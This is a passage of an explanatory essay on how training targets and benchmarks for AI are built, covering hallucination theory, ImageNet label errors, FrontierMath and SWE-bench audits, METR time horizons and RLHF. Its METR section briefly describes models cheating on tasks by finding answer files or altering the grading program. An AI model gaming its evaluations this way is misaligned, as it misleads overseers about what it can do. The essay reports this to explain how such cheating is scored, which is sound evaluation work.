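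But people in such a world would also write about other things. Sailors might record that a departing ship's hull disappears before its mast, or that the pole star sinks lower as they sail south. Astronomers might note that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round. A spherical Earth predicts all of these with a few rules, whereas a flat Earth needs a separate explanation for each. A large enough model might therefore represent the Earth internally as something like a sphere, because that helps it predict the height of a star in a ship's log, and still complete "The Earth is" with "flat". To get it to answer "round", someone would have to reward it for something other than matching the text, such as predicting the measurements of the next voyage.

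Experiments can partly test whether training favours true answers in this way. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) studies small models trained on text that gives true and false answers to the same question equally often. Random errors vary, so any single wrong answer is rare and a model will give it a lower probability than the correct one. To remove this advantage, the paper compares the probability of the correct answer with the summed probability of all the false ones. A model with 86 million parameters still favoured the correct answer, at 59.0%. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance on the main collection of text.

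When the false answers in those collections followed a consistent rule, no model of any size preferred the truth. Models did prefer the truth to a consistent false rule that was constructed differently, and the paper leaves open which properties of a rule decide this. So flat-Earth writers who each invented their own excuse for the vanishing hulls might be easier to see through than writers with a well-developed flat-Earth astronomy. Silver's case is harder than this experiment because nobody in his world has written down the correct answers, whereas the experiment's text included them.

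Several groups have trained models only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest of these models, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its makers had to train it from scratch because telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 does not reliably remove what it learned from later text. They also avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, since these can insert present-day facts.

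*Chronologic* (2026) tested how much probability various models give to authentic answers from the past. The version of Talkie trained only on text scored highest in every category. Models trained mostly on recent text could do worse than random guessing on long answers, because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability. The test measures agreement with what people wrote at the time, so a model can fail on style alone, regardless of how much it has learned from later science.

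When a model trained on old text predicts later text badly, that is very weak evidence of how mistaken the old worldview was. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the loss of Talkie, which has a cutoff of 1930, rises by 41%, from 1.138 bits per byte on text from before its cutoff to 1.605 on text from after it. But the loss of a Llama model with a cutoff of 2023 rises by about as much, 42%. Models trained on old text also don't settle whether Patel was right to say, while summarising Sutton's side, that a model trained on data from 1900 could not come up with relativity. GPT-1900, which has that cutoff, has only 3.29 billion parameters, and its failure could be due to its size.

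The model in Silver's world would probably keep completing the sentence with "flat". The text might contain enough to expose the error if people had recorded observations that conflict with their belief and something other than next-word prediction used them. If nobody had ever looked at a ship on the horizon or an eclipse, no method of reading the text could expose the error, and someone or something would have to make those observations.

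### Why true text can still produce false statements

People who study hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, have to decide what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it can produce statements absent from Wikipedia. By this definition, a model from the flat-Earth world would be hallucinating if it stated that the Earth is round.

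In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) assume that every statement in the training text is valid, and show that a model fitted to it should still produce false ones. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

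Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. If *E* is the number of plausible false statements, any language model can take the test by accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and rejecting it otherwise. With *V* for the number of valid statements, the result is

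rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − *V*/*E* − *δ*

A model can make two kinds of mistake on the test. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E* and will output it correspondingly often. If it rejects true statements, it gives them less probability than they have in the training text, so it must assign the difference elsewhere. The two corrections at the end account for the part that could be assigned harmlessly, and the rest goes to false statements. The factor of 2 is there because each kind of statement makes up half the test.

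Birthdays make *V*/*E* small, since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the text never mentions somebody's birthday, a model cannot work it out from any pattern, so it cannot tell the true date from the false ones on the test. It will therefore get the date wrong when it writes one.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the researchers expect a base model (one trained only on the text) to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. They are not claiming that models forget whatever they have seen only once.

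The 20% figure applies to large samples. For a collection of *N* examples, the full theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* and a small term for the number of wrong answers. If *δ* is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples and only about 8% with one million.

The argument depends mostly on that last condition, calibration. *δ* measures the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training text gives them. A model that always answered "I don't know", or one that only recited its training text word for word, would never state a falsehood, but it would predict new text poorly. Kalai and colleagues show that if *δ* is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so ordinary training should bring *δ* close to zero. They also reproduce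 a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The other assumptions are less worrying. The birthday theorem requires that the facts follow no pattern, that each fact is written in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect errors to become more common when these conditions fail or when the text contains mistakes that a model can copy, though they do not analyse copied mistakes formally. They note that a model that perfectly matched the distribution of error-free text would make no errors, but would need a prohibitive amount of text. The false dates therefore come from having too little training text, and would appear even if that text contained no mistakes.

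Some model errors have nothing to do with missing facts. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found one. The paper that discusses this example treats the error as a weakness of DeepSeek-V3, since both models probably learned from similar text.

Hallucination is not inevitable after post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". Post-training already reduces the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models copy from text. Kalai and colleagues think confident guesses persist partly because of how people grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right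 is worth making. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence in a birthday would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it would score better by responding "I don't know".

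## Human labels as training targets and as tests: images, mathematics and code

A photograph has no next word to predict, so the researchers who first trained large image classifiers had to pay people for targets.

### How people made ImageNet's labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into categories. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the images were labelled.

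The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts and arranges them from general to specific. The makers picked 1,000 concepts so that none contained another. In 2012 they replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, so 120 of the 1,000 categories are now dog breeds.

Next, they searched the web for images of each concept. For the whippet, a small racing dog, they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The search that found each image also gave it a provisional label.

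Finally, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a definition of the concept and marked the candidate images that showed it. Several workers voted on each image. People agree more readily on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat, so the makers first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, and used the results to decide how much agreement the remaining images needed.

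Workers only had to accept or reject one suggested label, not choose between 1,000 categories. This made the job feasible, but a worker could accept a plausible label without finding out that a better one existed. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) gave annotators the original task with other candidate labels for the same images. For more than 70% of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least half as often as they accepted ImageNet's. Much of what looks like human judgement in these labels may therefore come from the search engines.

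### What a classifier learns from the labels

A classifier learns from a label the same way a language model learns from the next word, with 1,000 categories in place of the vocabulary. If a photograph of a desk has the label "desktop computer", training raises the probability of "desktop computer" and lowers the probabilities of the other 999 categories, including "monitor" and "computer keyboard", even if both are visible.

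Beyer and colleagues used images of desktop computers to test whether classifiers learn the habits of the labelling process along with the objects. More than three quarters of the images that contain a desktop computer also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that recognised everything in these images and then named one of the correct categories at random would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time. Two of the strongest classifiers matched it 71% of the time. Some of this gap could come from a sensible preference for the most prominent object, but the pattern held across many categories. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labels.

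### The human error rate

The competition gave each classifier five guesses per image and counted an error only if none matched the label. By this measure, the winner's error rate fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014. To see how people would do, Russakovsky and colleagues built an interface that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example images each, and two expert annotators took the test.

The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning model of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. The second annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. The 5.1% that people later quoted as human performance on ImageNet is therefore the first annotator's score alone.

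The two annotators also made different mistakes. At least one was right on 97.6% of the 204 images that both labelled. Of the first annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between similar breeds or species, and 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet did better with breeds but missed small and thin objects, such as an ant on a stem.

An "error" here is a disagreement with the label, and people make many such errors even though people made the labels. Beyer and colleagues point out that the animal labels indirectly include expert opinion, because the images came from specialist websites. Somebody who knew the dog had already written down its breed, and the crowd only had to confirm it. A model trained on such labels can therefore beat a trained annotator at dog breeds without beating the people who wrote the websites. This is one ambiguity in the argument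 for a human limit, since the limit could mean the ability of a typical person or the combined ability of all the contributors.

### Losing marks for a correct answer

Suppose a test has 100 photographs and 10 of them have the wrong label. Classifier A recognises all 10 mislabelled objects and 85 of the other 90. Classifier B recognises 88 of those 90, but on the mislabelled photographs it usually gives the same wrong answer as the label.

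| | Right on the 90 good labels | Right on the 10 bad labels | Repeats the bad label | True accuracy | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 85 | 10 | 0 | 95% | 85% |
| Classifier B | 88 | 2 | 8 | 90% | 96% |

Classifier A is better but scores 11 points lower. A classifier that was always right could score no more than 90% on this test, so any higher score comes partly from repeating mistakes in the labels.

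B could plausibly repeat mistakes on photographs it has never seen. If the same search engine supplied both the training and test images, and it returned school buses for "passenger car" both times, B has learned to call a school bus a passenger car. Random slips by individual workers would do much less harm, because no classifier could learn to predict them.

To find out how far this had gone on the real ImageNet, Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set. They collected suggested labels from 19 models and had five computer vision experts label 256 images as a standard. They used that standard to pick six models whose combined suggestions included 97% of the correct labels. If all the models agreed with an image's original label, the researchers kept that label. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged whether each suggested label was present, answering yes, no or maybe.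 A statistical method that estimates how error-prone each rater is then combined the answers. The final set had 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no label.

They then scored the original labels as if a classifier had produced them. The original labels named an acceptable category for 90.02% of the images, compared with 90.55% and 90.54% for the two best individual models and 91.20% for a combination of three models. By then, models trained on ImageNet's labels agreed with a careful second round of human judgement slightly more often than ImageNet's own labels did.

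This is a real counterexample to the claim that a model cannot surpass the labels it learned from, but the margin is only half a percentage point, and models helped choose which labels the raters saw. The six models that suggested labels included only one of the two leading models. Raters also did not re-examine the images on which all the models agreed with the original label, so any mistake that the labels and all the models shared remains.

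### How many of ImageNet's labels are wrong

A year later, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. Their method, confident learning, uses a trained classifier's predicted probabilities to flag examples whose labels are likely to be wrong, taking into account which categories people often confuse (a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player"). Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example and chose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither.

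The workers confirmed about half of the flags on average, which implies that at least 3.3% of the labels across the ten test sets were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, the classifier flagged 5,440 images, and the workers confirmed 2,916 of them as errors.

Correcting these labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers, but the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a replacement label. NASNet-large, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake its larger relative ResNet-50 if the share of these mislabelled images in the test rose from about 3% to 9%. They suggest two explanations: larger models may learn systematic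 labelling errors more thoroughly, and researchers may have spent years choosing designs that scored well on the uncorrected labels.

The way the ImageNet images were selected may also explain why ResNet-18 came first. A ResNet-50 flagged the images, and an image entered this group only if the workers accepted that classifier's suggestion. The corrected labels are therefore ones that a ResNet-50 had already predicted, which gives a similar model such as ResNet-18 an advantage, so I would not read much into its first place. The finding that large models reproduce wrong labels is better supported, because it fits the desktop computer example above.

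Experts who spent 67 seconds per label, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds, also found problems with 16% of the images that the classifier had not flagged. In over half of those images, both the given label and another one applied.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to label the images again from scratch. The annotators drew a box round every object that stands out on first viewing and assigned it a category. The researchers found that a third of the images contain objects from more than one category and 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000. Some corrections needed evidence from outside the picture. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly distinguish from the American sidewinder. The annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the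 label to "sidewinder".

The published error rates vary enormously, mostly because the researchers asked different questions:

| Check | Images examined | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 1,500 test images | The label is incorrect | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd | 5,440 flagged validation images | Fewer than three of five workers chose the given label alone | 5.8% of the whole set |
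| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | 1,934 validation images | The label is incorrect, or another label applies too | About 20% |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 validation images | The label is incorrect | About 12% |

If 12% of the original labels are wrong, a classifier that made no mistakes would match about 88% of them. The three-model combination that Beyer and colleagues tested matched 89.0% and also made genuine mistakes, so it must have repeated a fair number of the wrong labels.

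Volkov and colleagues also rescored existing models. Classifiers trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2% in accuracy, while multimodal language models (chatbots that accept images) gained 5 to 6%. One would expect this difference if the classifiers had learned the label errors and the chatbots had not, but the new scoring is also more lenient because it accepts any of the objects in the picture.

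The researchers first assumed that good guidelines and trained people would be enough, but they report that they were not. In an earlier case study on difficult images, they had shown annotators the cases in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disagreed with their labels. The annotators admitted a mistake or added the model's answer to their own in about half of these cases, and were right in the other half. Annotators now see suggestions from such models in a second round of checking, so the ground truth is no longer purely human, although people still make the final decision.

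### Training on images with fewer hand-made labels

Russakovsky and colleagues predicted in 2014 that collections of billions of images would make it impossible to get even one clean label per image. Three systems get around this problem in different ways.

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. In each training step, it scores how well every image in a batch fits every caption. The target for each image is its own caption, and vice versa, so training raises the scores of the matching pairs relative to the mismatched ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, somebody writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a whippet", and picks the one that CLIP scores highest for the image. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labels that ResNet-50 was trained on.

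CLIP still learns from what people wrote, but they did not write the captions as labels. Captions therefore share a weakness with the next words of a text, which is that they may not give the information a label would. The owner of the whippet might have captioned the photo "Sunday morning". Somebody also has to list the categories before CLIP can choose between them. Google's SigLIP 2 (2025), a successor, covers many languages and adds training targets that come from the images themselves. In 2026, image–text models also help to make labels. To help annotators overlook fewer objects, Volkov and colleagues showed them the 20 likeliest categories for each image according to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

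Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, draws masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. Painting a mask by hand is much slower than clicking on a label such as "dog", so Meta had the model produce more of the masks in each of three stages. In the first stage, annotators clicked on an object, the model proposed a mask, and the annotators corrected it. Meta retrained the model on the results. In the second stage, the model filled in the masks it was confident about, and annotators added the objects it had missed. In the last stage, the model produced masks without annotators, starting from a grid of points on each image, and a filter kept only the stable ones. The final dataset has 11 million images and 1.1 billion masks, over 99% of which the model produced.

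People supplied the first masks, the corrections and the decision about what counts as one object (a shirt, or the person wearing it), but they did not draw a billion masks. SAM 3 (2025) also accepts a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and marks everything in the image that fits it. Meta used AI models to check many of the proposed masks for SAM 3's training data, and had people focus on the harder cases. Volkov and colleagues now use SAM 3 to locate objects in their second round of checking.

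DINO (2021), also from Meta, uses no labels or captions. It gives different crops of the same photograph to two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. The teacher's output is the student's training target, and the teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. Both copies could minimise the loss without learning anything useful by giving the same output for every image. DINO avoids this by subtracting the teacher's average output, so that no single answer dominates, and sharpening the result, so that the output doesn't become uniform.

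The network learns to represent an ear and a tail of the same dog similarly, but it doesn't learn the word "dog". To get a classifier, researchers add a small component trained on labels, or compare a new image with labelled ones. DINO was also trained on ImageNet's photographs, without the labels, but people had framed those photographs, and crowd workers had removed the ones without a recognisable object. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) extends the approach to 1.7 billion images and 7 billion parameters. The images are still selected from what people chose to photograph and post, but hardly any of the training signal comes from annotation.

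Image models improved while their training went from using one human label per image to almost none. This is good evidence that progress in vision is not limited by how fast people can label images. Testing has changed much less. OpenAI and Meta both used ImageNet's labels to show that CLIP and DINO worked, and if 12% of those labels are wrong, a better training method does not correct them.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

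When models do well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that models still get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows that this selection can raise the share of wrong labels. All 66 classifiers in the study that had trained on ImageNet's labels misclassified the same 1,892 of its 50,000 validation images. According to the annotations by Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, which are what the builder of a hard test would want.

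The arithmetic is simple. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of images that survive the selection, and *c* the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

*θ* = π*c*/*f*

With *θ* at 61%, π at 11.1% and *f* at 3.8%, *c* is about 21%. By the same reasoning, about 1.7% of the correctly labelled images survive. So a wrongly labelled photograph is about twelve times as likely as a correctly labelled one to end up in the hard test, because even an excellent classifier fails it.

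Guo found the effect in one published test but not in another. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. In ImageNet-A, one annotator found wrong labels in about 10% of the images, which is no worse than in ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of single objects after models had misclassified them, so a human check after the selection may largely prevent the effect.

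The same thing happens without anyone selecting examples. As models approach a perfect score on any test, a growing share of the questions they still fail have wrong answers in the key.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maintains it with support from OpenAI.

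In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then checked the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It has 338 problems, down from 350, so Epoch removed 12 and corrected about 135.

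Experts wrote these problems, and they took more care than a crowd worker who spends five seconds on a photograph. But a problem that takes days to solve also takes a long time to check, and few people can check it. The expert who wrote it is the person least likely to notice that its wording is ambiguous. The corrections raised models' scores and left their rankings broadly similar, as they had on ImageNet. The earlier scores had therefore understated models' ability, and a model that solved every problem correctly would have lost marks on a large part of the old test.

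The review began with AI, so a mathematician did not have to rework all 350 problems to find the ones that deserved attention. On tests this difficult, models are becoming useful for finding mistakes in the human-written answers used to grade them.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Tests of programming seem safer, because a computer can run the code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the best-known one. The model receives a real open-source project's code and a problem report, then changes the code. The benchmark then runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. The 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects.

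People wrote the tests, usually to check one particular fix. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes, and some task descriptions had several valid readings. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed independently by three experts, and kept 500 tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected code which did what the task asked. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, before anyone had audited the other 362. (Since OpenAI picked the tasks that a strong model failed, Guo's result would predict a high rate, and the 59.4% should not be applied to the rest.)

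One of OpenAI's examples involves SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. A developer had fixed three separate problems in one function with a single set of changes. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two. In another case, the tests load a new helper function by the exact name the original developer gave it, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check whether its solution works.

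Three experts had approved each of these tasks. They could read the description and the tests, but they could not easily imagine every correct solution in advance. Tests that reject correct solutions make the score too low, and this flaw is much easier to find after seeing hundreds of failed attempts. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original fixes from the benchmark, which suggests that the solutions had been in the models' training data and made the score too high in places.

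OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, using an automated pipeline that examined models' attempts and the records of their failures to flag likely flaws. SWE-bench Pro also takes its tasks from the history of software projects, so it has the same problem that a developer's tests were designed to check the developer's own change, not to recognise every other change that would work.

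### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

Tests can also accept bad work, as Reed argued from the example of SWE-bench. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review code that models had written. Four maintainers reviewed 296 submissions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that they would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the automatic tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests* gives rejection rates from half to two thirds for individual models.

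Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either, so the researchers mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted and used the results as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of those changes on a second review and 40% of a model's submissions, the model's adjusted rate would be 40 out of 80, or half. The finding that about half of the passing submissions would fail review already includes this adjustment.

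Some rejections concerned code quality, which a project may reasonably care about and a user might not. But The Decoder notes that many were for code that did not fix the underlying problem or broke something else. Unit tests check the cases somebody thought of, so a change can pass all of them and still be wrong.

METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what models can do. A human developer whose change is rejected gets comments and tries again, and the models had only one attempt. The models also date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The result is about the test: a pass rate of 60% does not mean that a project could use 60% of the code. (The stakes are higher when developers use such tests as rewards, because training then favours anything that passes.)

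### Human completion times and METR's time horizons

METR also measures models by time horizon, and here the ground truth is how long people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has people with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, records how long the successful ones take, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve. In simplified form,

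probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon depends on *t*, the time a person takes to complete each task, and *t* takes more work to measure as models improve. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, only long ones can be used to locate its horizon. Having three people complete each of twenty 16-hour tasks takes 960 hours, or 24 working weeks, not counting attempts by people who give up. Where METR lacks a successful human attempt, it uses an estimate of how long the task would take. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times, the horizon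 of a model measured mainly on those tasks would be about double too. The times also depend on who does the work, because someone who knows a codebase may fix a problem in an hour that would take a capable newcomer a day.

A second difficulty is how to score a model that cheats, for example by finding the file with the answers or altering the program that grades it. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks and passes six, two of them by cheating. If METR counts those two as successes, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is above eight hours. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is below eight hours. If it leaves them out, the rate is four out of eight, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly eight hours.

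METR has generally counted detected cheating as failure. This is reasonable, because the model did not do the task, but it assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. It also depends on detecting the cheating, which usually means that people, or models that people have checked, read the record of what the model did. The more often models cheat, the more the headline number reflects this scoring decision rather than performance on the tasks.

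### Published tests become training goals

Even a test with a perfect answer key measures something different once developers start aiming for it. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argues this in his 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*. He says that the popular tests which models solve within 18 months of publication, such as SWE-bench, are training goals for the companies rather than truly unseen tests. Training on the test questions themselves would be scientifically dishonest, but a company can buy new examples that closely resemble them, at prices that run from thousands of dollars into the millions, and Lambert describes this as very common. He gives FrontierMath as one example of the tests on which leading models started at 0 to 5% and models that may have trained on data in the same format soon scored above 20%.

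Lambert thinks researchers solve the areas they focus on and rarely solve others by accident. If so, a steep rise on one test is weak evidence that a model is getting better at everything. It can still be good evidence that the model is getting better at that kind of task, since people also learn mathematics by practising on similar problems. The rise on SWE-bench Pro fits Lambert's account, but it would also fit a general improvement in programming, and we cannot tell which occurred from the pass rate alone.

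If Lambert is right, human labour contributes to these scores twice, first when experts write the test and again when companies pay for data that resembles it. Developers could automate the second contribution if models learned to write the practice problems and check the answers. They would still need a test that the training data was not built to match, and the corrections to FrontierMath show how much work it takes to write one without mistakes.

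## Human judgements of model answers

Developers can write a unit test to check whether a program sorts a list, but not to check whether a letter of condolence is good. For tasks like writing the letter, they show people several answers from a model, ask which is best, and train the model on those choices. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the Stanford lecture slides *Learning from Human Feedback*, Yang gives two reasons why imitating good answers isn't enough. Open-ended writing has no single right answer to imitate, and next-word training penalises all mistakes in the same way, although some matter much more than others. Suppose a text says to take 5 mg of a drug quickly, and a model gives the same low probability to "5" and to "quickly". The loss is the same for both words, even though replacing "quickly" with "rapidly" would be harmless and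 replacing "5" with "50" might kill someone.

### From comparisons to a reward

Judges usually compare answers instead of scoring them, because one person's seven out of ten is another person's five. Developers then turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like the rating system for chess players. Each answer has a score *r*, and

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

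If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified to output one number for a whole answer. Its loss on a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. Suppose it scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, but the judge picks A. The model gave A a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31 nats. As in next-word prediction, the slope of the loss for each score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 0.27 − 1 = −0.73 for A and 0.73 − 0 = +0.73 for B. One training step of size 1 moves the scores to 1.23 and 0.77, which raises A's predicted probability to 61%.

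Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all judges. If half the judges prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones, the reward model will score both about equally, even though none of the judges see them that way.

A judge's choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the choice is predictable, falling to 0.84 bits if 73% of judges would choose the same way. A written answer of 500 characters contains roughly 300 to 650 bits at Shannon's rates for English, though many of those bits encode unimportant choices of wording. Because each judgement provides so little information, RLHF depends on a model that has already learned most of what it needs from text.

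### Backflips and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that human judgements, though each carries little information, could be enough to teach a new skill. Simulated robots and game-playing programs learned about their goal only from people's comparisons of pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer. A reward model learned from the comparisons while the program was training, and the program tried to raise the score that the reward model gave it.

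On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the tasks' real reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program improved on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On one robot task, human feedback worked better than feedback computed from the programmed reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful intermediate goal.

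The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. They could all recognise a backflip, although none of them could have demonstrated the right sequence of forces on the robot's joints. So people can use their judgement to train a model to do something they cannot do themselves, as long as they can tell when the model has done it.

### InstructGPT

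Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The training had three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some submitted by OpenAI's customers.
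2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first step wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human labels.

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if every prompt had nine answers, all the rankings together would have held at most about 76 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

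In the third step, the model doesn't simply maximise the reward. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, it maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln( *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) )

where *π* is the model in training and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the model from the first step. The second term penalises the model for making an answer much likelier than it was at the start. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Yang's slides explain that without this penalty, the model could drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

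The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. The good answer's probability rises to 45% with *β* at 0.5, and to 99.96% with *β* at 0.1. If the reward model mistakenly scored the poor answer higher by 1 instead, then with *β* at 0.1 the trained model would give the poor answer almost every time.

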